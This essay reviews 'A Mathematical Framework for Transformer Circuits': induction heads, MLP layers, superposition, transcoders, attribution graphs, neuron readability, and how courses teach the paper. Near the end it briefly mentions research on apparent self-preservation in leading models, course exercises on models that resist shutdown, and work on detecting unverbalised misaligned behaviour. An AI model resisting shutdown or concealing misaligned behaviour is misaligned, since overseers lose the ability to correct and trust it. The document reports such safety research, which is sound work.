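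A replication published with the 2022 paper also supports this view, at least for two-layer models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced an induction head's attention with a simple rule, under which the head attends to the start token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss caused by removing the head, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. The 35% figure from Redwood's later causal scrubbing came from a stricter test.

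The opposing view is that the textbook algorithm describes little of what induction heads do. Researchers select these heads using random tokens, on which induction is almost the only useful strategy. The translation head had a copying score of only 0.20. Some heads with high induction scores early in training later become function-vector heads. Variengien did not know whether the two-head account was "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on".

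The evidence suggests that the exact rule of matching one token and copying the next is too narrow to describe many heads in large models, but several of the best-studied exceptions still do something similar. It is still unknown how common this is among all the heads that pass the random-token test. The answer also depends on how loosely one defines a match, since almost any use of earlier text could count as induction if any similarity counts as a match.

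Applying Scherlis's method to a large model could distinguish between the two views. Researchers would select heads by their induction scores and run the model on ordinary text, not passages chosen for repetition. They would measure how much the loss rises without those heads, then restore the heads with their attention set by each of two fixed rules. The first rule would allow only exact matches, and the second would allow similar meanings or roles, using a measure of similarity chosen before the test.

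Suppose removing the heads raises the average loss by 0.010. If exact matches recover 0.008 of that, the textbook algorithm accounts for most of the heads' effect. If exact matches recover only 0.002 but the broader rule recovers 0.008, they are mainly induction heads in the broader sense. If neither recovers more than 0.003, most of their effect comes from something else. The test should remove related heads both individually and together, because when only one is removed, others that do a similar job can compensate for it.

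## Evidence from large models on MLP layers and on what one head does

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" leaves MLP layers out of its main equations, though large models use them alongside attention heads. These layers hold about two thirds of a large model's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues warned that less than the remaining third could be understood without them, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers. The paper also treats the attention head as its basic unit, but later studies of large models have found that a single head can do several unrelated things.

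### Where path expansion stops

Path expansion reaches the input of the first MLP layer. In a one-layer model with an MLP layer after the attention heads, the numbers that enter the neurons' non-linear function are given by

Id ⊗ W_I W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_I W_OV^h W_E)

where W_I is the MLP layer's first matrix. This is the equation for a one-layer model's logits with W_I in place of W_U. For each neuron, one can list how much the present token raises or lowers its input, and how much each earlier token does so when a head attends to it. The output side is also simple. If W_O is the MLP layer's second matrix, W_U W_O gives each neuron's direct effect on every logit.

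The non-linear function comes between those two steps. Suppose it replaces negative numbers with zero, and a neuron receives 2 from the present token and −3 from an earlier token through a head. The total input is −1, so the neuron outputs 0. Applying the function to each route separately would give 2 and 0, which add up to 2. The neuron's output therefore can't be split into one term for each route, and the multiplying out has to stop there. One could record which neurons were above zero and hold that fixed, as with attention patterns, but this would leave out the only non-linear step in the MLP layer.

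Elhage and colleagues thought the only way forward was to work out what each neuron represents, as researchers had done for vision models. They had reason for optimism because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage features to line up with single neurons, and because there are four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. But they made progress mainly with neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They suspected that superposition was limiting their progress.

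### Superposition in two neurons

Suppose two neurons have to represent three features:

| The text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| a date | 0 | 1 |
| a recipe | 1 | 1 |

A later layer can still tell the features apart. If n1 and n2 are the two activations, it can compute max(0, n1 − n2) for French, max(0, n2 − n1) for a date, and max(0, n1 + n2 − 1) for a recipe. Each formula gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other two. But a French text with a date sets both neurons to 1, so the later layer detects a recipe instead of French and a date. The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a follow-up to the paper, demonstrated the effect in small trained networks.

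Neuron 1 responds to both French and recipes. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that superposition is only one possible cause. Suppose the same two neurons store only two features, French as (1, 1) and dates as (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features because the features are not lined up with the neurons, but the two directions are at right angles, so a later layer can read either feature without interference.

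### Replacing MLP layers so that paths add up again

If neurons mix features, researchers can train a substitute that separates them. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input, with only a few of its units active at a time. Researchers call these units features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's circuit tracing uses transcoders and what the original version of the method left out.

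An active feature's input is a weighted sum of the residual stream, and its output is a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, that is added to the stream. If the attention patterns and normalisation scales are held at their recorded values, everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear. The input of each active feature is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier features and from the token embeddings, plus fixed terms and an error term for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. Researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph. This extends path expansion to paths that run from feature to feature as well as from tokens to logits.

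Suppose a feature for "Sally" has an activation of 2 at an earlier position, and a head gives that position an attention weight of 0.8. If the head's OV matrix turns the feature's vector into one whose dot product with a later feature's input weights is 1.5, the "Sally" feature contributes 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the later feature's input through this head. The 0.8 is taken from the recorded attention pattern, so the graph doesn't show why the head gave the position that weight.

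That number is often what we want to understand. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the original graph, a strong edge ran directly from the "Sally" features at the earlier position to the output. The edge shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War had an equally unhelpful edge from the letter "B" to the answer "B".

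### Explaining the attention scores

Kamath and colleagues used the attention score formula from "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", x_i^T W_QK x_j, to explain where heads attend. If each residual stream vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. "A Mathematical Framework" had expanded second-layer scores in the same way, but over pairs of heads.

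On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end had high attention scores for two reasons: the earlier token was a name, and it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This required changing 3–10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that later heads normally compensate for the change.

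An earlier set of heads had carried "Aunt" forward one position, as previous-token heads do. Their scores depended mainly on a match between a first name and the title before it, though the researchers had not yet analysed the effect of position. In a second prompt, about "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches added to the score independently. One paired "Mary" with "the token after Mary", which is the textbook induction match, and the other paired two features for names of aunts or uncles. The textbook circuit is recognisable here, but it determines only part of the score.

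The original graphs also added up the contributions of all heads, which hid mechanisms that depend on which heads carry the information. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model said "Yes", and when "yellow" was changed to "red", it said "No". In both cases, fairly generic features at "banana" contributed strongly to the result, and the main difference was which heads carried them. What the researchers call concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, while discordance heads did so when they did not match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped the model check "18+5=23".

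Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test whether an OV table copies. Eigenvalues are also useful for W_QK, where they are mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads, as one would expect if concordance heads attend to matches and discordance heads to mismatches.

The method explains each token's score but not how the other tokens' scores affect its weight. A head may give a token a high weight because every other token scored poorly, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Shlegeris raised the same objection to skip-trigrams.

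Tracking heads also makes the number of possible routes grow rapidly with depth. With 12 heads per layer, a vector can cross each attention layer in 13 ways, through one of the heads or around them all, so there are about 138 billion routes between two features ten layers apart. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, to split the stream into features after every layer. Each route along an edge then passes through at most one head. But these autoencoders, unlike transcoders, do not replace the MLP layers, so contributions through those layers lose the linearity that transcoders had restored and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

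### How readable single neurons are

Transcoders are worth training only if a model's own neurons are hard to read. Several studies from 2026 dispute that premise. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits using neurons alone.

The claim became widely known through Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked with Olah on the vision network InceptionV1 and helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now considers this a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from those neurons. A well-known InceptionV1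 neuron also responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata attributes this to a V shape that the two share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. After Cammarata improved the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, 99–100% of them were. For the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary checks gave these estimates, which count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately:

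- About 90% have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- About 2–4% are not yet understood.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. Many neurons that look polysemantic turn out to have started with one meaning and broadened from it during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Imperfect tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One tool used only the text before a token, so it did not show that a neuron associated with the Titanic often detects that "boat" comes next.

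Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

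A companion study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer measurements on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its small MLP layers for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers found that most neurons have one dominant role, but some are polysemantic.

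inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the deletion test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The companion study had also left one part of its model untouched, an expert that runs for every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Even if each neuron has a clear description, an explanation of one prediction could involve a very large number of them.

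Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron can add only multiples of one fixed vector, its column of the MLP layer's second matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron promotes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if we look only at its inputs, but its output has the same meaning in both prompts. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

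They found that facts are spread over many neurons, and that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. However, the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that such neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

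These studies measure different things, and Cammarata's 90% is the least certain result. Together they still give good reason to doubt that single neurons in current models are mostly unreadable, which the field had assumed since 2021. If the neurons are readable, the paper's equations for a neuron's inputs and outputs become more useful, because one can label each end of a path. But the neurons are still non-linear, so one still cannot multiply out a path through several MLP layers.

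### One head with several jobs

The algebra shows that the outputs of a layer's heads add up exactly, whatever each head does. This makes it natural to list the heads and give each a label, such as "previous-token head", but it isn't evidence that a head has only one function.

Luger and colleagues built the HeadVis tool to examine heads on a broad sample of text instead of on one task. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they re-examined an early head that other researchers had studied because it helps the model track line width. The head attends from each line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also does two unrelated things. The model splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

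To check that these were different behaviours inside the head, the researchers collected its queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it had the largest effect. They plotted these vectors along the few directions of greatest variation, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters. But when they tried every year from 1000 to 1999 in one fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed.

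A head can keep unrelated jobs separate because it can write along many directions, 64 in the paper's typical model. A neuron writes along only one, so a later layer needs other neurons to tell the neuron's different meanings apart. If a head used 20 directions for information about years, another 20 for word pieces and the rest for line breaks, a later layer could read each kind of information from that head alone. The researchers have not determined whether the head they studied works like this.

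A narrow test can also make a head look more specialised than it is. Earlier work had described one head as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped classify the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it attended to and copied content that earlier layers had marked as relevant. The features that mark such content are almost at right angles to each other in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably does one general job, but they have checked only a handful of examples and have no precise description to test.

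### A head that attends to the odd one out

A third head in the HeadVis study shows that a good controlled result can be far from a full explanation. This head mostly attends between names of places and people. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each say five cities are in one country, when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

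This behavior comes from the head's weights. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. (A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.) After the head applies its query and key matrices, the average is −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head therefore gives low attention scores to the country's own cities and neutral scores to the rest.

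On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". Those two tokens alone don't explain why. An earlier head had attended from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head used those features in its keys, so "a" counted as a mismatch with Ivory Coast.

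This is K-composition, the same kind of link that joins a previous-token head to an induction head. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The median attention with the other African countries was 0.27. The head was also active on some texts that did not involve places, so the researchers believe they have found only part of what it does.

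### One job spread over several heads

Conversely, a single job may be spread over several heads, so that none of them can be understood alone. The toy models described earlier are weak evidence for this. In Anthropic's 2023 models, two heads divided the work in an orderly way, and in the model whose heads rank the same tokens in different orders, a single head could have done the task.

Both examples are open to the criticism that if researchers divide a task into units the model doesn't use, they will find those units spread over several heads, whatever the model is doing. Luger and colleagues accept a related point, that it is unclear whether anything in real heads corresponds to toy models, including Anthropic's.

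In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the attention layers of a larger, 18-layer transformer, which they call a multitoken transcoder. Each of its 100,000 features becomes active at one position and moves to others along a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. A feature might use 0.6 of one head's pattern and 0.4 of another's.

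The researchers compared this with a version in which each feature could use only one head. That version needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer equally well. Its features were also harder to interpret and attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens. In another test, describing the values of all heads in two layers together took about half as many active features as describing each layer separately. The researchers concluded that jobs are probably spread across both heads and layers.

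A year later, several of the same researchers were more cautious, writing in the HeadVis study that they suspect such spreading but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". The two positions are compatible, because if several induction heads do similar work, one feature that uses all of them gives a shorter description even if each head is easy to understand by itself. The 2025 comparison therefore shows that single heads are an inefficient unit for describing a layer, but showing superposition would require a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head and clear when several are viewed together.

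### What remains of the QK and OV split

All of these methods still rely on the paper's distinction between where a head attends and what it moves. The distinction simplified the explanation of several heads that Luger and colleagues studied. The rhyming head mentioned earlier copies like a literal induction head, so only its QK circuit is unusual. The answer-selection head also copies in the same way every time, and only the features that guide its attention vary.

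Newer tools build in the distinction. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces the parts of GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder: one for queries and keys, one for values, and one for MLP layers. The query and key versions each use about 10 to 20 active features per token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* covers only the QK side and can measure how much of an attention score its features leave unexplained.

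Jermyn and colleagues found some evidence that a head's QK and OV circuits should not be studied entirely separately. Choosing features without regard to attention and then moving them through heads mostly gave worse results than learning both together. The head with three jobs may illustrate why. When it attends from "776" to "1", it moves information about a year, and when it attends to "interpret", it moves information about a word. One label for its QK circuit and another for its OV circuit would not show which attention goes with which content. The algebra still separates the two matrices exactly, but describing the head requires pairing their parts.

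The size of those parts is another difficulty. A neuron's output is one direction, while a head's QK and OV matrices can each have a rank of 64 or more. Current substitutes for attention layers usually give each feature a single output direction. A behaviour such as induction has to copy many kinds of content, so these substitutes split it into many features. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size for these behaviours and found a continuous range of sizes. Luger and colleagues doubt that sums of rank-one heads can reproduce every real head well, and know of no complete description of a high-rank head.

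According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team that published the paper had focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into parts. Over the past year, it has shifted towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words.

Another way to get readable parts is to train the model differently. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One circuit closes a string in Python code with the right quotation mark. It uses one neuron to detect quotation marks and another to distinguish single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output in its keys and the second's in its values, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type.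 A student who knows the QK and OV circuits can read this mechanism directly from the weights. The researchers found that sparser weights made a model less capable for its size, and they had not been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

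## The record of its use in courses

Many teachers of mechanistic interpretability use "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", but they often assign only part of it, and some courses leave it out. Neel Nanda, a co-author, is its most persistent advocate.

### Nanda's advice to newcomers

Nanda has published reading lists and study guides for the field since 2022. He warns readers that he recommends much of his own work, so his praise is not independent evidence of the paper's value. His guides still record how one experienced teacher's use of the paper changed.

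In his first annotated list, from 2022, he told readers to study three parts closely: the residual stream and the QK and OV circuits; skip-trigrams and their bugs; and induction heads, including why they need K-composition. In an early getting-started guide, the paper was optional reading, and only as far as the two-layer models. The main task at that stage was to write a working copy of GPT-2 in a notebook that came with tests.

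New researchers often come up with an elaborate explanation where a simple one would do. In the same guide, Nanda told them to check first whether some mix of bigrams, skip-trigrams, copying and induction, all of which the paper describes in its small models, could produce the behaviour they had found.

In 2024, Neel Nanda listed the paper under foundational work in his revised reading list and called it an "absolute classic". He had earlier advised people to watch his video walkthrough before reading the paper in depth, but he now said he had heard that the video worked better afterwards.

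Nanda's September 2025 guide lists the paper under mathematics, of which he considers linear algebra by far the most valuable for the field. He highly recommends giving the paper to a language model and asking it to write exercises that test the student's intuitions about transformers. He also warns that language models are poor critics, and suggests that students present their own explanations as someone else's when they ask for feedback.

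The guide allows at most a month for the basics and tells students not to spend it only on reading. They should code a small transformer and learn four techniques:

- activation patching, which swaps activity from one run into another
- linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations
- sparse autoencoders
- collecting the texts that most strongly activate a unit

The paper introduced none of these. Direct logit attribution, which follows from its account of the output as a sum, is only "nice-to-have".

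### The paper as a coding exercise

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London that ran twice in the first half of 2026. One set of its exercises turns the paper's account of induction heads into code. Students work on a two-layer attention-only model with TransformerLens, a library that Nanda started. The library stores nearly every internal value from a run under its own name and gives access to all the weights. In outline, the work has three stages:

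1. The student runs the model on a block of random tokens repeated once and plots each head's attention pattern. An induction head shows up as a diagonal stripe, because it looks back the same distance throughout the second copy.
2. The student uses direct logit attribution to see how much each head raises the logit of the correct next token.
3. The student multiplies out the QK and OV tables to check that the induction head copies, and that its keys use what the previous-token head wrote.

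*ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, a third-party explainer, presents these stages as progressively stronger evidence: patterns provide clues, attribution measures contribution, and weights show the mechanism.

In the third stage, students also learn how low rank saves memory in practice. A full OV table for 50,000 tokens would take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The two narrow matrices that produce it take up only about 26 megabytes, so students store those and compute entries when needed.

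In his 2025 guide, Nanda tells students to prioritise the first three sections of this set, which cover tooling, direct observation and patching. The section closest to the paper, on reading the circuit from the weights, comes later. A student in a hurry can therefore learn to detect induction heads without tracing K-composition. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, a learner's account from 2023, is consistent with this. The writer spent about eight hours on a similar exercise from another curriculum, mostly working through ARENA's material. The notes define an induction head by where it attends and what it predicts, and do not mention the previous-token head.

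Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, announced a large expansion of the course in *New ARENA material* (2026). McDougall recommends building a transformer from scratch before starting the new exercises, and describes the introductory interpretability set as "very useful groundwork" for some of them. ARENA's reports on both 2026 courses list induction heads among the week's topics, but don't specify which topics are compulsory. In *Unit 2* from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, the core resources are ARENA's sets on building transformers and on induction heads. Six others are optional, including those on superposition and on the circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 Small.

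McDougall has also changed ARENA's advice on using AI. Earlier versions told students to complete the exercises without a coding assistant, because it was important to understand details such as the matrix multiplications inside attention. McDougall now leans towards letting more students use language models to move faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. The new advice suits the newer exercises better than the one on induction heads, which mostly teaches those matrix multiplications.

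### University courses that assign it, and some that don't

A course on large language models at the University of Chicago made the paper a starred reading for 1 April 2026. Students had to read only the part before the section on two-layer transformers, which leaves out composition. They also had to read the 2022 study of induction heads through the end of its arguments, so they meet induction heads mainly through a study that defines them by behaviour. The course expects students to know the transformer architecture already. It tests the readings with short quizzes at the start of lectures, and in an exercise called "Roast or Toast" students either criticise a paper or propose an extension.

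Other teachers cover the paper in more depth. In the *Interpretability* lecture slides, Minneker (2026) expects students to learn to trace a computation through circuits with zero, one and two layers, and to distinguish probing evidence from the causal evidence that patching provides. Heidelberg University's *Fundamentals* slides, from the winter of 2024–25, go through skip-trigrams, their bugs and induction heads, and end with review questions, such as what a second layer makes possible.

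The paper is optional in some courses. Northeastern University's *Week 1* lists it as supplementary reading, described as "Dense but foundational", and requires the more accessible *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* instead. The class still teaches the residual stream, but with simplified equations in which a block's attention and MLP layers both read the same vector. Some models work that way, but in the standard design the MLP layer reads the stream after attention has added to it.

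In January 2026 the University of Amsterdam's logic institute, the ILLC, ran a four-week project called *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*. The ILLC suggested "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" to students who wanted to start early. In the project itself, students were to apply existing libraries to a new model, and a detailed understanding of the techniques was not a goal.

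Two other courses from spring 2026 don't list the paper. A Berkeley reading group (Fithian, 2026, *AI Interpretability*) introduces circuits through *Zoom In*, the 2020 article on vision models, and later spends a week on causal scrubbing. Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) assigns a reading on induction heads, with *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* as a bonus.

The paper is therefore standard reading in a loose sense. Teachers in several countries treat it as a basic reference, but a student can take a course on interpretability without reading it. These examples can't show what share of courses assign it, because a search for courses that use a particular paper will mostly find courses that do.

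### Why teachers choose it

The paper's vocabulary is probably the main reason it remains well known. But students can now learn the terms from a textbook or a lecture, as in the first Northeastern course, so the vocabulary is a better explanation of why teachers mention the paper than of why they assign it.

The paper's algebra is a better reason to assign it. A student who can multiply matrices can check most of the equations, which is unusual for research on language models. This may be why Nanda's early guide and the Chicago course stop at the same place, although neither gives a reason. The faulty composition diagram and the causal scrubbing results both concern the two-layer models, which come after that point. But Shlegeris's counterexample concerns one-layer models, so the first half has problems too.

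The paper's small models help with practical work. A typical two-layer model has about 81 million weights, including the unembedding matrix, and takes up about 325 megabytes at four bytes per weight. According to Nanda's early guide, a free online notebook can handle GPT-2 Medium, which is about four times as large. But many interpretability papers study small models, so size alone can't explain why courses use this one.

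Teachers also have plenty of ready material, including pen-and-paper exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread and coding exercises in ARENA. McDougall tries to end each section of an exercise set with something satisfying to look at, such as a plot, and the diagonal stripe of an induction head is a good example. But these materials are partly a result of the paper's popularity, because people tend to write exercises for papers they already want to teach.

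Nanda also had a part in much of this material. He recorded the video walkthrough and discussed the paper on the AXRP podcast (2023). His notebooks were the starting point for several sections of ARENA's chapter on transformers, and he spoke to its students in January 2026. Readers may find the paper on a reading list, in ARENA and through TransformerLens, but these are not independent recommendations, because Nanda had a part in all three.

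Nanda's support alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a paper core course material. He was the first author of *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which reverse engineers a small network that learned modular addition. He has also promoted that paper, including in the AXRP interview, and considers it one of the most rigorous pieces of reverse engineering in the field. Yet BlueDot makes the exercises on that topic optional and the ones on induction heads core. Nanda says nothing important in the field has properly built on the grokking paper. Later researchers have reused the ideas in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" far more, which gives teachers a stronger reason to cover it.

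This is only one comparison, and some teachers have other priorities. In *Summer Deep Reading on Deep Learning (Transformer Circuits)* (2026), the University of Michigan Medical School announced a journal club that would start with grokking and try to make the mathematics accessible.

### Objections to recommending it

One objection is that the paper is hard to learn from without help. McDougall wrote a walkthrough, *Induction heads illustrated*, to explain how the circuit works. One reader commented that they had read the paper, watched a video and started on the notebooks, but still needed the walkthrough to get a feel for subspaces and composition. People who leave grateful comments are not a representative sample of readers, but the learner whose notes used the "Dursley" example also had trouble with composition.

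Buck Shlegeris raised a more serious objection when Nanda published his 2024 list. In his view, the claim that one-layer models are equivalent to skip-trigrams is wrong, and many people believe the induction head hypothesis more strongly than the evidence supports.

Nanda called this a fair point and said he would add it to the list. He recommended the paper mainly because it helps people reason about the pieces of a transformer, even if it "somewhat overclaims" about how well its methods explain tiny attention-only models. He considered the strict induction head a good example of an algorithm attention can carry out, even if it does not describe trained heads exactly. He agreed that nobody should recommend the paper blindly.

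Shlegeris accepted that thinking through the ideal algorithm was healthy, but he thought students should know that the algorithm "isn't much of what those heads are actually doing". His claim seems too strong for two-layer models, because exact matching accounted for most of an induction head's effect in Redwood Research's earlier test, though not in its stricter one. It is still unclear whether the claim holds for large models.

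Both positions are compatible with teaching the paper if the warning comes with it. Nanda's 2022 list shows how easily the warning can get lost. He told newcomers to study the first and fourth arguments of the follow-up paper on induction heads and skim or skip most of the rest because it went "way overboard on rigour". Those two arguments cover the timing and the examples from a large model, but not the experiments that removed heads. A student who followed this advice would see the most striking results without learning how much weaker the evidence was for large models. Nanda did caution that the timing result was somewhat overblown and seemed sensitive to the learning rate and position encoding. The Chicago course assigns all six arguments, which gives students a better chance to notice the difference in evidence.

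### A field with less interest in full reverse engineering

Elhage and colleagues hoped that understanding small models completely would lead to a similar understanding of large ones. In his 2025 guide, Nanda explains why he is now pessimistic about this kind of ambitious reverse engineering, and a note added in December points to essays on a more pragmatic approach. The Berkeley group assigned two of those essays in its fourth week, a week after *Zoom In*.

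In the guide, Nanda often recommends starting an investigation by talking to the model and varying the prompt. One project he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in leading models, began with these simple methods and never needed more complicated ones. A student could do this kind of work without knowing what an OV circuit is.

Courses are changing too. Five of ARENA's new exercise sets are in a chapter on alignment science, which covers topics including models that resist shutdown and AI agents that test other models for bad behaviour. Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* describes a broad introduction that includes probing, steering and sparse autoencoders, with an emphasis on causal methods. After ARENA's June 2026 course, one participant asked whether it should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability because industry priorities had changed.

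The paper's mathematics is still relevant to the new material. Another of ARENA's new exercise sets has students build attribution graphs from scratch, including the code that removes weaker connections. A student who has already multiplied out a one-layer model will recognise the method. The case for teaching the paper as preparation is therefore strongest for students who will trace circuits, and weaker for those who will mainly use probes or study behaviour.

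### What the surveys measure

A syllabus records what a teacher assigned, and says nothing about how many students finished the reading or understood it. ARENA's surveys come closer to measuring learning. In its reports on the courses that began in January and May 2026, ARENA compares participants' ratings of themselves, out of 10, before the course and on its last day:

| | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
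|---|---|---|
| Participants surveyed | 29 | 26 |
| Confidence in mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Self-study needed to match the week on interpretability | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| Chose interpretability as their favourite topic | 15 | 9 |

In the later course, participants' confidence in building a one-layer transformer from scratch also rose, from 6.6 to 9.2. The final ratings came three weeks after the interpretability week, so the excitement of finishing an exercise does not fully explain the gain. ARENA does not explain why the estimate of self-study time fell. Possible reasons include better AI tutors and a different mix of participants.

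These figures are very weak evidence about the paper. The week covered about a dozen topics, and the surveys had no question about what participants had learned from any particular reading. Several people in the later course said that they or others had got only about halfway through the material. There was no comparison group, and participants rated their own ability instead of taking a test.

Confidence is also a poor guide to understanding in this subject, as charlesr-w's friends found. ARENA asked participants to review their first self-ratings. In the earlier course, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the later course, most thought their ratings had been accurate, but a sizeable minority thought they had been too low.

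Neither the ARENA reports nor the course pages measure what students learn from the paper itself. Chicago's quizzes could provide some evidence if the teachers published the questions and results. A more direct study would divide similar students into three groups. One would read the paper, another a general introduction such as the *Primer*, and the third would do only the coding exercises.

All three groups would take the same test before they started, soon after they finished and again a month later. The test could ask students to write down the value matrix of an induction head, and to predict how a head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" affects the probability of "keep … in bay". It should also include a model with MLP layers, to check whether students recognise that they can no longer multiply out every path. If the group that read the paper did no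 better than the others, teachers could assign the shorter introduction or the exercises and keep the paper as a reference.
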